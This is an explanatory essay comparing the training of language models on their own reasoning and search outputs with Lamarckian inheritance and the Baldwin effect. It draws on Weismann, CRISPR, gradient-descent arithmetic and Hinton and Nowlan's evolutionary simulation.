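# Lamarckian and Baldwinian readings of training a model on its own reasoning and search

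## Training a model on what it worked out, and the biological terms used for it

A language model can often work out an answer that it would not have given immediately. Developers can then train the model on that answer so that it reaches it sooner next time. This resembles an old idea in biology, usually credited to the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, that traits an animal acquires during its life can pass to its offspring. Biologists abandoned this idea as the general explanation of heredity. A subtler idea survived, the Baldwin effect, in which learning influences the course of evolution although nothing learned enters the genes. Either idea can describe a model that trains on its own reasoning, but they lead to different expectations.

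Suppose someone asks a model for the last digit of 7 to the power 222. If it has to answer at once, it guesses, usually wrongly. If it can reason first, it writes that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, that 222 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and that the answer is therefore 9. A program confirms the answer. The developers add the question and the worked solution to a training set, along with several thousand other solutions the model produced in the same way, and train the model on this set. Later, someone asks for the last digit of 3 to the power 151. The model immediately looks for the repeating cycle and gets 7, although the training set didn't include that question. Developers do train models this way, though this example is invented.

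Training a model on what it worked out turns text it produced on one occasion into a lasting change in the model. Describing what was transferred, and to where, requires some terms.

The *weights* are the numbers inside a neural network that training changes and that persist from one use to the next. The *context* is the text a model has before it during one use: the question, any instructions, and whatever the model itself has written so far. When the use ends the context is lost, unless someone stores it or trains on it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the standard formal description, in which a model is a function $p_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for the weights. The function takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities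 along a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ gives the probability of that answer:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The *policy* is this distribution over outputs, the one that a model with given weights produces for a given input.

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each line joins the context and changes the probabilities of everything that follows. For example, once the model has written that the cycle has length four, the digit 9 becomes a much more likely answer, even though the weights have not changed. *Search* means any procedure that spends extra computation on one problem to find a better output than the policy gives at once. A chess program does this by looking ahead through possible moves, and a language model can do it by making fifty attempts at a problem and using a checker to keep the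 correct ones.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples. It normally works by gradient descent, which for a single example amounts to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The update changes every weight slightly in the direction that makes the solution $y$ more probable after the question $x$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Because all questions share the same weights, the step also changes the answers to other questions. Practice on powers of 7 can therefore help with powers of 3, but training can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

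Fine-tuning passes on the style of the training text as well as its content. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks the word "wait", which many reasoning models write before rechecking a step, across 120 model versions. Developers had fine-tuned 14 of the models on reasoning text, starting from base versions that did not write the word. After fine-tuning, 13 of the 14 wrote it, at a median rate of 3.54 times per thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning (training that scores a model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more probable) rarely produced the word when developers applied it directly to a base model. Reasoning text for fine-tuning often comes from another, stronger model, so these figures are good evidence that models pick up habits from training data, but weaker evidence about what a model learns from its own reasoning.

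### Lamarck's laws and Weismann's barrier

An organism's *genotype* is the genetic material it inherits. Its *phenotype* is the body and behaviour that develop from that material in a particular environment. One genotype can produce different phenotypes in different conditions, a capacity biologists call *plasticity*. Lamarck described an example in *Zoological Philosophy* (1809; English translation 2000), the water crowfoot, which grows finely divided leaves under water and broader, simply lobed ones where its stem reaches the air.

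Lamarck did not think that surroundings reshape an animal directly. New surroundings give it new needs, the needs lead to new habits, and the habits exercise some organs and leave others idle. Two laws then do the work:

- **Use and disuse.** In an animal that has not reached the limit of its development, sustained use of an organ strengthens and enlarges it, while constant disuse weakens it and in the end makes it disappear.
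- **Inheritance of acquired changes.** Reproduction preserves in the young what individuals have gained or lost in this way, provided that both sexes, or at least the parents of those young, share the change.

Lamarck's famous example is the giraffe. It lives where the ground is almost always bare, so it has to stretch for the leaves of trees. Lamarck held that this habit, kept up for a long time by the whole race, had lengthened its neck and front legs.

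The law of use and disuse concerns changes within a single lifetime, and a modest form of it is true, since exercise builds muscle. The problem is the further claim that offspring inherit such changes. That claim was respectable for most of the nineteenth century, and Darwin held a version of it. *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (Thomsen and Rasmussen, 2023) quotes a passage from *On the Origin of Species* in which Darwin had "little doubt" that use enlarges parts of domestic animals and that their young inherit the enlargement.

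The German zoologist August Weismann attacked the idea in the 1880s. He distinguished the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, from the soma, the rest of the body. Hereditary material passes from germ cell to germ cell, and each generation's body develops from it without passing changes back. Offspring therefore can't inherit changes to a parent's body. Later biologists called this the *Weismann barrier*.

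Weismann also ran an experiment in which he cut off the tails of white mice, bred them, and repeated this with some of their young for five generations. The mutilated parents produced 901 young, all with tails of normal length. Cutting off a tail is neither use nor disuse, so the result bears only indirectly on Lamarck's giraffe. Weismann chose mutilations because supporters of acquired inheritance cited them as direct evidence, and he conceded that five generations could not settle the matter alone.

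Weismann's more fundamental argument is about mechanism. A parent's scar, for example, could not leave a small copy of itself in an egg cell, because an egg cell contains no skin. The body would have to make a quite different change in the egg, exactly the one that would put scar tissue in the right place many stages of development later. Weismann could not conceive of a mechanism that would do this and saw no sign that one existed.

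Biologists almost universally rejected Weismann's detailed theory of the hereditary substance but kept his conclusion, as Bline, Le Goff and Allard (2020) recount in *What Is Lost in the Weismann Barrier?*. They rebuilt it on lineages of cells, and then on genes after Gregor Mendel's work on heredity resurfaced in 1900. *Energy, ageing, fidelity and sex* restates Weismann's position in modern terms: phenotype arises from genotype, and genotype arises only from an earlier genotype. Molecular biology later supplied a physical reason for this, since cells use DNA sequences to build proteins but information does not flow back from a protein into the DNA. Because natural selection could explain the same adaptations without this backward flow, acquired inheritance had little left to explain.

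Epigenetic changes are a limited exception. They affect which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence, and some of them pass between generations. Ganem and Sarkies (2026) explain in *Epimutations* that such a change fades by dilution unless a mechanism renews it in every generation. The worm *C. elegans* has an enzyme that does this by making fresh copies of small RNA molecules, but even there the changes last a median of only three or four generations. Mammals lack that enzyme, and they strip most of the relevant chemical marks from their DNA as germ cells form and again in the early embryo. Bird (2024), in *Transgenerational epigenetic inheritance*, judges the evidence inconclusive for many of the forms that would matter most. Biologists also disagree about the label. The subtitle of *Environmentally Induced Epigenetic Transgenerational Inheritance and the Weismann Barrier* announces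 the dawn of a neo-Lamarckian theory, while *From Environmental Epigenetics to the Inheritance of Acquired Traits* calls "Lamarckian" incorrect here. Either way, inheritance that usually fades within a few generations is a poor candidate for the general mechanism of heredity.

In *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could steer evolution even if offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. He argued that animals that can learn a useful behaviour stay alive, which gives selection time to favour inborn variations in the same direction. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson named this the Baldwin effect in 1953, according to Radick's *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900*.

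### Weights as genotype, one context as a lifetime

To carry these ideas over to a trained model, people usually pair the terms as follows.

| In biology | In a trained model |
|---|---|
| Genotype | The weights |
| Phenotype | The model's behaviour in one context |
| Lifetime | One context, from beginning to end |
| Reproduction | A training update, which produces new weights |

Plasticity then has a natural counterpart, since the same weights behave differently in different contexts.

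The machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman defends a version of this pairing in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He thinks training is more like evolution than like human learning. Training needs an Internet's worth of text, takes place in a separate phase before use, and can wreck an old skill while adding a new one. People tend to find this odd because they compare training with human learning, but evolution is also slow, packs an enormous amount of ancestral experience into DNA, and can lose old abilities. Buckman compares human learning instead with the way language models pick up a task from a few examples or an explanation in the context, quickly and with no change to the weights. Training also resembles evolution mathematically, since under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, the direction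 in which fitness rises fastest. Gradient descent calculates such a direction explicitly, which is far more efficient than waiting for some organisms to outbreed others.

Buckman does not claim the analogy is perfect, and expects something better to replace it. Large models already have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and a model at the start of a session can do far more than a newborn. The weights may therefore hold much that each person has to learn afresh.

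Buckman's main case is training on text that people wrote, where the question of acquired characteristics hardly comes up because the material comes from outside the model. It does come up when a model trains on its own outputs, as in the example of the last digits. Ordinary use of a model maintains something like Weismann's barrier, and a stricter one than the biological original, because the weights don't change even if the model reasons for hours. Training on the resulting text deliberately opens that barrier. Gradient descent is the apparatus that Weismann could not conceive of, since it works out a change to the weights that makes a given piece of text more probable. Whether this counts as "Lamarckian" depends on what exactly passes from the behaviour into the weights.

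The biological terms fit training least well when applied to reproduction. In nature an individual keeps more or less the genome it was born with, and a population evolves because some individuals leave more offspring than others. Developers normally edit one model in place, so the "parent" is a set of numbers that the update has overwritten, and the "offspring" is the same network with slightly different numbers. No population of models breeds or competes. Any selection is usually among outputs, as when a checker discards wrong solutions before training. Thomsen and Rasmussen warn that the replicating entities may be hard to define outside biology. Their example is a self-driving car, whose software they class as Lamarckian because engineers can update it at any time, while its physical parts can only be replaced. By that standard almost any software update would count as Lamarckian, and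 the term would tell us very little about training in particular.

The idea of a lifetime also fits poorly. A giraffe has one life, but the same weights can run in thousands of contexts at once, and a single update commonly averages over many of them. What those contexts have in common adds up in the average, while their peculiarities partly cancel. This slightly resembles Lamarck's condition that both parents share the change, although the model "inherits" from many simultaneous lives.

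Saved notes, like weights, can outlast a context. A model may write them to a file that a later context reads. Baldwin called the equivalent among animals "social heredity", meaning the handing down of behaviour through imitation and instruction. Saved notes can change what a model does later, but deleting the file removes their influence. Training changes the weights themselves, so its effects can't be removed by deleting a file of notes.

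The biological terms are useful but fit imperfectly, so each use of them needs checking against the actual procedure. When a model trains on its own searches or chains of thought, one question is whether the method copies what the model found, as in the Lamarckian reading, or favours weights from which the model can find such things more easily, as in the Baldwinian reading. Another is how the training affects the model's dispositions, its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways across situations. If training copies what the model found, a habit that appeared in one round of reasoning might be fixed in the weights by the next, and people who read the reasoning beforehand might be able to predict this. If training instead rewards the ability to reach a good result, the change could be slower and the reasoning a poorer guide to what ends up in the weights.

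## What makes inheritance Lamarckian

People call almost anything "Lamarckian" if one individual acquires it and passes it to another. In *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson objects with the example of a dog that catches fleas and passes some to another dog. The fleas are an acquired character, but no biologist would call this Lamarckian inheritance. Following the philosopher David Hull, Hodgson concludes that the term makes sense only with something like the distinction between genotype and phenotype. The fleas alter the second dog's phenotype, but Lamarckian inheritance would require a change in an animal's phenotype to alter that animal's own genotype.

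*Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* (Koonin and Wolf, 2009) adds requirements drawn from modern genetics. Something in the environment has to cause a heritable change, the change has to affect particular genes, and it has to adapt the organism to whatever caused it. In Darwinian evolution, the environment only selects among changes that arose for other reasons.

For trained models, these requirements reduce to a test with four conditions:

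1. *Acquisition*: the trait arises during a lifetime.
2. *Content*: information about the trait itself reaches the inherited material, and not only information about how well the trait paid off.
3. *Direction*: the resulting change in the inherited material is towards that same trait.
4. *Retention*: descendants show the trait without acquiring it again.

The test doesn't require an acquired change to be useful. Koonin and Wolf stress that Lamarck had only beneficial changes in mind, but a mechanism that can write a good habit into a model's weights can also write in a bad one. The test also doesn't rule out selection. Hodgson points out that Lamarckism and Darwinism are compatible, since a population could inherit acquired traits and still evolve because some members leave more offspring than others.

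### What fails the test

Under random mutation with selection, a mutation might give a giraffe calf a longer neck, which helps it eat better and leave more young. Its descendants have long necks from birth, so retention holds. Acquisition fails because the calf did not get its long neck by stretching. Content also fails because the calf's survival carries no information about which of its thousands of features helped.

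Payoff contains much less information than content. Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* gives the example of a program that sorts items into ten classes and puts a class 8 item in class 3. If the program receives the right answer, it can record that such items go in class 8. If it receives only a bad score, it can rule out class 3, which leaves nine candidates.

Evolutionary algorithms solve problems by mutating and selecting candidate solutions. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) compares Lamarckian and Baldwinian versions of these algorithms, in which a local search tries to improve each new candidate. Suppose the candidate is the string 0110, and the search finds that 0111 is better and scores 9. The Lamarckian version stores 0111 and the Baldwinian version stores 0110, both with the score 9. Selection uses the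 same score in both cases, but only the Lamarckian version passes on the string that the search found. In the Baldwinian version, a descendant of 0110 has to repeat the search.

Meeting the test doesn't guarantee better results. Neuroevolution uses evolutionary algorithms to design neural networks. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) applies it to networks whose connections also change during each trial, and compares writing those changes back into the genotype with discarding them after the trial. Learning curves and final performance were very similar, apparently because most of the benefit came from adapting within the trial.

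Heritable changes caused by the environment can lack direction. Many cells, for example, mutate faster under stress. Koonin and Wolf call this "quasi-Lamarckian" because the environment triggers the mutations and the organism can benefit from them, but the mutations are random.

Bacteria and archaea have one mechanism that meets all four conditions, the CRISPR-Cas immune system. When a virus invades, the system inserts a short piece of the virus's DNA at a dedicated place in the cell's genome. The cell then makes RNA from the insert and uses it to find and destroy matching DNA. Its daughter cells inherit the insert, so they resist a virus they have never encountered. In *Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity*, Koonin and Wolf apply this conclusion only to systems that favour foreign DNA. Other CRISPR systems take up DNA indiscriminately, including the cell's own, and selection then removes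 the cells that attack themselves.

Teaching does not meet the content and retention conditions for Lamarckian inheritance. If a mother learns Latin and teaches it to her daughter, nothing about Latin enters the mother's egg cells, and the daughter has to learn it from the beginning. Some social scientists reply that habits are the cultural equivalent of genes, and that practice turns behaviour into habit. Hodgson accepts that practice forms habits, but thinks that habits formed this way are not inherited, because the pupil copies the teacher's behaviour and does not receive the teacher's habits directly.

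Giving one model's solution to another model as context is teaching in this sense, because the second model's weights stay the same. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions is a mixed case, because the solutions reach the small model's weights but arose in a different model's "lifetime". The Lamarckian label fits best when a model trains on something it found itself.

### Mutation that is neither random nor Lamarckian

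A process can be nonrandom without being Lamarckian. *An abstract model of nonrandom, non-Lamarckian mutation in evolution* (Vasylenko and Livnat, 2026) simulates a population of genomes, each a string of zeros and ones. A genome's fitness is the share of a long list of logical conditions that it satisfies. In each generation, the fittest genomes survive, for example the top half. The program then trains a small neural network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, on the survivors. The network learns which values tend to occur together, and the program samples the whole next generation from it.

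Mutation in this model is not random in the biological sense, which requires a mutation's causes to be unrelated to its effects on the organism. Here the value of one gene depends on the values of others. Vasylenko and Livnat checked this on small problems by having the network fill in the last gene of a genome from the rest. In large enough populations, the completed genomes were fitter than genomes whose filled-in genes had been shuffled.

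The mutation is not Lamarckian either. The genomes learn nothing during their lives, so they have no acquired traits to pass on. The network also receives only the surviving genomes, with no information about the environment or the fitness rule. In a typical comparison, a population with ordinary random mutation did better for the first few generations, but the network-based population then overtook it and stayed ahead until progress levelled off after 400 to 500 generations. Vasylenko and Livnat gave the network generous computing power and don't claim that it resembles real genetics, because they aim to show that a third option is coherent.

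Whether the model's inheritance counts as Lamarckian also depends heavily on what one calls the genotype. Vasylenko and Livnat treat the strings as genomes and the network as the source of mutations. One could instead treat the network's weights as the genotype and the strings as its behaviour. The same program would then be a model that trains on the best of its own outputs, and information about those outputs would reach the inherited weights. This second reading is the usual one for language models.

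### The inversion objection

Even if an organism had a channel from its body to its genes, it would need to know what to write. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, best known for a simulation of the Baldwin effect, raise this as a computational objection to Lamarckism. Genes shape development, development produces a brain, and the brain learns from experience. Write this whole process as a function $F$ from a genotype $g$ to the behaviour $b$ that the adult ends up with:

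$$b = F(g)$$

An animal computes $F$ just by growing up. Suppose it has learned a better behaviour, $b^*$. Making $b^*$ inborn would require finding a new genotype $g^*$ whose carriers show $b^*$ without learning it, which means working backwards from behaviour to genes. This would be very hard even if one knew exactly which behaviour to pass on, because each gene can influence many connections in the brain, the genes' effects do not simply add up, and chance plays a part.

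Weismann had similarly questioned how a scar could change an egg cell. Turney met the problem in a working program whose genotype was a string of bits. The bits set the preferences of a decision-tree learner, a procedure that builds a flowchart of yes-or-no questions from data. Building a tree from the bits and the data was easy, but Turney knew of no algorithm for working back from a good tree to the bits. Vasylenko and Livnat compare that task to reversing a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo.

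The objection is weak when the acquired trait and the inherited material have the same form. An evolutionary algorithm can replace 0110 with 0111 because the string is both the genotype and the solution. The objection is also weak for CRISPR-Cas, because a piece of viral DNA is already in a form the genome can store.

Mathematical models can also assume the problem away. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, represent Lamarckian learning by letting inherited behaviour $f$ move a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the best behaviour $p$ in each generation:

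$$f_{t+1} = f_t + \lambda\,(p - f_t)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap. $\lambda$ combines how much individuals learn with how faithfully they pass it on. Lo and Zhao say the equation gives the direction and speed of learning, not the means. That is reasonable for a study of speed, but Hinton and Nowlan's objection is about the means.

Training can't simply copy a language model's answer into its weights, because the answer is text and the weights are billions of numbers, with no place to paste it.

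### How gradient descent gets round it

Suppose search has found a good output $y$ for a question $x$. Training on $y$ applies the fine-tuning step described earlier, written here with $\pi_\theta$ for the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the log-probability of $y$ rises as that weight increases.

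*Backpropagation* is the procedure that calculates this list. A network turns a question into probabilities through a long series of simple operations, each with a known derivative. Backpropagation starts from the output and works back through the series, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule, until it reaches every weight. This takes only a few times as much computation as producing the probabilities.

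To see why this amounts to a local inverse, let $z$ be the network's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. For small changes in the weights,

$$\Delta z \approx J\,\Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each weight affects each logit. This is the forward direction, from weights to behaviour. Backpropagation goes the other way:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^{\top}(e_y - \pi)$$

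Here $\pi$ is the list of current probabilities, and $e_y$ is a list with 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The bracket is the gap between the behaviour the developers want and the model's current behaviour, and $J^{\top}$ turns this gap into a change for every weight. Because $J^{\top}$ is the transpose of $J$ and not its inverse, the step doesn't produce exactly the requested change in the logits. It still follows the direction in which the log-probability of $y$ rises fastest, so a small enough step always increases that log-probability unless the gradient is zero.

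Animals have nothing comparable, because no organism stores the derivatives of its own development. Hinton had co-authored a paper on backpropagation the year before his work with Nowlan, and the two cite it as a better way for an animal to learn within its lifetime, not as a way to change its genes.

Gradient descent also solves an easier problem than the one in the objection. Hinton and Nowlan's function $F$ includes all the trial and error of learning. The training step only has to make $y$ more probable as a direct output. It doesn't have to reverse the search that found $y$, which may have involved fifty attempts and a checker. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves a related result for models that train on text that some process has already filtered. Ordinary next-token training recovers the filtered distribution, or the closest one that the model can represent,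 without repeating the filtering.

### A worked example

Suppose a model chooses among three answers, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and −1. To get probabilities, it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Search shows that C is right. Training then takes one gradient step of size 1 to raise the log-probability of C. For simplicity, the step is applied directly to the logits, so each logit changes by the corresponding entry of $e_y - \pi$.

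| Answer | Logit before | Probability before | Change | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 70.5% | −0.71 | 1.29 | 54.4% |
| B | 1 | 25.9% | −0.26 | 0.74 | 31.2% |
| C | −1 | 3.5% | +0.96 | −0.04 | 14.4% |

One step makes C about four times as likely. B also becomes more likely, although it is wrong, because A loses so much more.

If the model had learned only from right-or-wrong feedback on each guess, it would have needed about 28 guesses on average to produce C once. Random mutation of the weights would be far slower still. In a network with a billion weights, a small random change typically changes the probability of the right answer by about one thirty-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same size, and about half the time it makes the right answer less likely.

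The step meets the first three conditions of the test. The model found C during use, C itself appears in the update, and the update moves the model towards C. Retention is gradual. After one step the model still gets the question wrong six times out of seven. A second step raises the probability of C to 38%, and a third raises it to 61%.

### What the step leaves open

The inverse is local, meaning it is accurate only for small changes. In the example, the gradient predicts that a step of size 1 will raise C to 15.7%, close to the actual 14.4%. For a step of size 3, it predicts an impossible 312%, when the actual figure is 76%. Developers therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient each time.

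Many weight changes would also produce the same output. Suppose a logit is $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and the question makes $h_1$ equal 1 and $h_2$ equal 2. Adding 1 to $w_1$ would raise the logit by 1, as would adding 0.5 to $w_2$, or adding 0.2 to $w_1$ and 0.4 to $w_2$. Gradient descent changes the weights in the same proportions as the last option, which is the smallest change that works.

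All three options have the same effect on this question, but not on others. If another question makes $h_1$ equal to 3 and $h_2$ equal to −1, the options change its logit by +3, −0.5 and +0.2 respectively. The effect on other questions therefore depends on how the network represents them. A model that trains on one solution about powers of 7 may inherit a general method, a single memorised answer, or something in between, and the update rule alone does not determine which.

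## The Baldwin effect and Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

Unlike a gradient step, which copies an answer into the weights, the Baldwin effect involves no copying, yet it can turn learned behaviour into inborn behaviour over many generations. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn and Baldwin reached the idea independently in 1896. Lamarckians were then arguing that the fossil record showed changes too rapid for natural selection, and the three men replied that learning could produce such changes by Darwinian means.

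According to Turney's *How to Shift Bias*, Baldwin was particularly concerned with complex instincts. Natural selection has to build an instinct in small steps, but part of an instinct seems useless on its own. Suppose a bird could live on hard nuts if it picked them up, flew over a rock and dropped them. An inborn urge to pick up nuts is useless to a bird that never drops them. But if the bird can learn to drop them, the urge becomes valuable because the bird has less to learn. Birds with the urge eat better and have more young, so the urge spreads.

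Once nut-dropping is common, the drawbacks of having to learn it start to matter. Each young bird wastes weeks on trial and error, and some starve. A bird born with an urge to drop nuts avoids this, so selection now favours that urge too. After many generations the whole routine may be instinctive. The biologist Conrad Waddington used the term *genetic assimilation* for this kind of change, in which a trait that once needed learning or some other trigger comes to appear without it.

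The effect therefore has two phases. Selection first favours the ability to learn, and later favours needing to learn less. The first phase can happen without the second.

### The costs and benefits of learning

Turney complains that computer scientists concentrated on the early phase and came to see the Baldwin effect as simply learning helping evolution. Learning does help evolution in some circumstances. An animal that can adjust its behaviour tries many variations on its inborn behaviour, so its success depends on roughly the best behaviour it can reach, not only on the one it was born with. A genotype that is nearly right then does better than one that is far off, so selection can improve genotypes gradually.

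Learning also takes time and energy, and an animal is vulnerable until it has finished. An unlucky individual may never have the experience it needs to learn from, and one that learns about snakes by trial and error may be killed by its first mistake. These drawbacks favour instinct in a stable environment. If the environment keeps changing, a fixed instinct can stop being useful, so learning is worth its drawbacks and assimilation may never happen.

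Turney lists ten such trade-offs, one of which concerns goals. Evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but no animal can work out which of its actions will do that, so animals pursue simpler goals such as eating sweet, fatty food. Learning makes them better at reaching those goals, but this helps evolution only while reaching them also leads to more descendants.

Turney uses the example of the long neck to show that the Baldwin effect is not Lamarckian. A short-necked animal that stretches to reach leaves passes on its ability to stretch, not a stretched neck. Selection improves that ability over many generations, which keeps the population fed until variants with longer necks appear and spread. *Beyond the Baldwin Effect* likewise notes that the population seems to inherit acquired characteristics, though Weismann's barrier stays intact in every individual.

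### The rules of the simulation

The bird and giraffe examples show that the effect is possible, but not how large it might be. Hinton and Nowlan built their simulation to find out, and chose an extreme case.

Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and 20 genes, one for each connection. A gene comes in three forms, or *alleles*:

- **1** makes the connection present, which is correct.
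- **0** makes it absent, which is wrong.
- **?** leaves it to a switch that the organism can set during its life.

The network is useful only if all 20 connections are right. Getting 19 right is no better than getting none right, so without learning, evolution can do no better than search at random for the one correct combination among $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576.

The first generation has 1,000 organisms with random genes. Each gene is 1 with probability 0.25, 0 with probability 0.25 and ? with probability 0.5. During its life, an organism makes up to 1,000 guesses, and in each guess it sets all its switches at random. If it finds the correct combination, it recognises this and stops. An organism that succeeds on guess $g$ has fitness

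$$1 + 19\left(1 - \frac{g}{1000}\right)$$

An organism with twenty 1s needs no guesses and has fitness 20, while one that never succeeds has fitness 1. Every organism with any 0s has fitness 1, because no switch can correct a 0.

The program then picks pairs of parents, with probability proportional to fitness. For each child, it cuts both parents' strings of genes at one random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. There is no mutation. The child inherits its parents' alleles but not their switch settings, so it has to find the right settings for its own ?s.

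The simulation fails the content condition for Lamarckian inheritance. The organism acquires something in its lifetime, but the only information from this that affects the next generation is how many guesses it took. The inversion objection does not arise here, so a Lamarckian version would be easy to write. An organism that succeeded with ten ? alleles would change all ten into 1s and have a perfect genotype within one lifetime.

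### The arithmetic of learning

The chance that an organism in the first generation has no 0 is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.0032. About three of the 1,000 organisms therefore have any chance of success.

With $q$ alleles of type ?, each guess is right with probability $2^{-q}$, and the chance of success within 1,000 guesses is

$$S = 1 - (1 - 2^{-q})^{1000}$$

For ten ? alleles this is 62%. The fitness formula amounts to starting at 20 and losing 0.019 for each guess. An organism makes $S/2^{-q}$ guesses on average, including those that run out of time, so its expected fitness is

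$$F(q) = 20 - 0.019 \times \frac{S}{2^{-q}}$$

With ten ? alleles, an organism makes 639 guesses on average, which gives an expected fitness of 7.87. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated the expected fitness for every possible number of ? alleles. The table below gives some of these values for organisms whose other genes are all 1.

| Number of ? alleles | Chance of success | Average guesses | Expected fitness | Gain from replacing one ? with a 1 |
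|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.9% |
| 13 | 11% | 941 | 2.11 | 49% |
| 10 | 62% | 639 | 7.87 | 48% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 128 | 17.57 | 7% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 16 | 19.70 | 0.8% |
| 1 | almost 100% | 2 | 19.96 | 0.2% |
| 0 | already correct | 0 | 20 | – |

Learning creates a fitness slope around the solution. An organism with ten correct alleles and ten ? alleles has an expected fitness nearly eight times the minimum, and replacing one more ? with a 1 raises that by about half. The slope is almost flat at both ends. With twenty ? alleles, learning hardly ever succeeds, and one correct gene makes little difference. With four, learning takes an average of 16 guesses out of the 1,000 allowed, so another correct gene can save very few.

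The three or so promising organisms in the first generation usually have more than ten ? alleles. They have no 0 alleles, and each gene is twice as likely to be ? as 1, so they average 13 ? alleles. This explains why Harvey expects only 0.56 successes in the first generation, while Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, expected about two, a figure that follows from assuming ten ? alleles. By Harvey's calculation, 57% of runs have no successful organism in the first generation.

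### What happens in a run

Very little happens at first. Even a successful organism will probably mate with an ordinary one, and if their child takes ten genes from the ordinary parent, the chance that none of them is a 0 is about 6%. The few children without any 0s still have a large advantage. Eventually successful organisms become common enough to mate with each other, and Belew describes what follows as an ignition. Within a few generations, 1s replace the 0s. Then 1s begin to replace the ?s, more and more slowly.

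In Harvey's runs, the takeover typically began between generations 5 and 15. Harvey marked the genes of the first highly successful organism and found that within about ten generations, half or more of all the genes in the population usually came from it. Its ? alleles spread along with its 1s only because they were in the same genotype. Geneticists call this *hitch-hiking*.

Random fluctuation then determines which allele survives at many of the remaining genes. If 90% of the population has a ? at some gene, the 1 can disappear by chance, and without mutation it can't come back. Harvey ran the simulation 20 times for 500 generations each. In 19 runs, at least one gene had become ? throughout the population. The final share of ? alleles ranged from 6% to 20%, the equivalent of one to four genes.

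Hinton and Nowlan attributed the persistence of the ?s to weak selection, since a few guesses are enough to set a few switches. Harvey shows that this is only part of the explanation. With four ? alleles, one more 1 gives an advantage of only 0.8%, but in a population of 1,000 that would normally be enough to overcome chance if both alleles were still common. Hitch-hiking had often made the 1 rare before this advantage could take effect. Which parts of the behaviour stay learned therefore depends partly on which alleles happened to be ?s in the first organism to succeed.

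Published accounts disagree about how many ?s remain. In Hinton and Nowlan's graph, the share of ?s levels off at about 45%. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, repeats that figure and reports that the 0s are gone by about generation 20. In Belew's replication, the share settled near 30%. Harvey could not account for the original 45% and suggested that the program had a quirk or that the graph, which was drawn by hand, was meant only as a rough indication.

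### Does the learned behaviour become inborn?

If 45% of the genes are still ?, the organisms have inherited a good starting point for learning the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. This is the main criticism that Fontanari and Santos (2017) make in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*. In their view, the original simulation and its many replications showed that selection favours the ability to learn, which is no surprise, but demonstrating the Baldwin effect also requires the ?s to disappear.

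They therefore ran the simulation until the population either became entirely 1s or could no longer do so. In one run, ? became the only allele left at one of the genes at generation 91, which made a population of all 1s impossible. With Hinton and Nowlan's settings, all 20 genes became 1 throughout the population in 16.7% of runs. Those runs took 2,026 generations on average, compared with the 50 generations shown in Hinton and Nowlan's graph.

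This is a strict standard. In Harvey's runs, 1s made up at least 80% of the genes after 500 generations, up from 25% at the start, so most of the behaviour had become inborn, even in runs where some of it never would. Hinton and Nowlan's graph also shows some assimilation, because the 1s began half as common as the ?s and ended more common. The criticism is right that 50 generations could not show a complete transfer, but the original result showed more than selection for learning.

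Fontanari and Santos also found that assimilation becomes less likely if learning is too easy. They varied the maximum number of guesses, keeping the fitness for immediate success at 20 and for failure at 1. With very few guesses, hardly any organism can learn the solution, so learning gives almost no advantage to those born close to it. With very many, each guess lowers fitness very little, so organisms with several ?s do almost as well as perfect ones. The chance of complete assimilation was highest at roughly $2^{0.4 \times 20}$, or 256 guesses. With that limit, replacing one of four ?s with a 1 raises expected fitness by about 3%, four times as much as with 1,000 guesses.

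When Fontanari and Santos made the number of guesses heritable, selection did not find this best value. It favoured organisms with more guesses, because the fitness formula gives them a higher score for the same result. Having more guesses helped the individual but made the population less likely to end up with the behaviour inborn. *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (2014) describes a related problem, the "hiding effect", in which strong learning masks the differences between genotypes, weakening selection between them and therefore assimilation.

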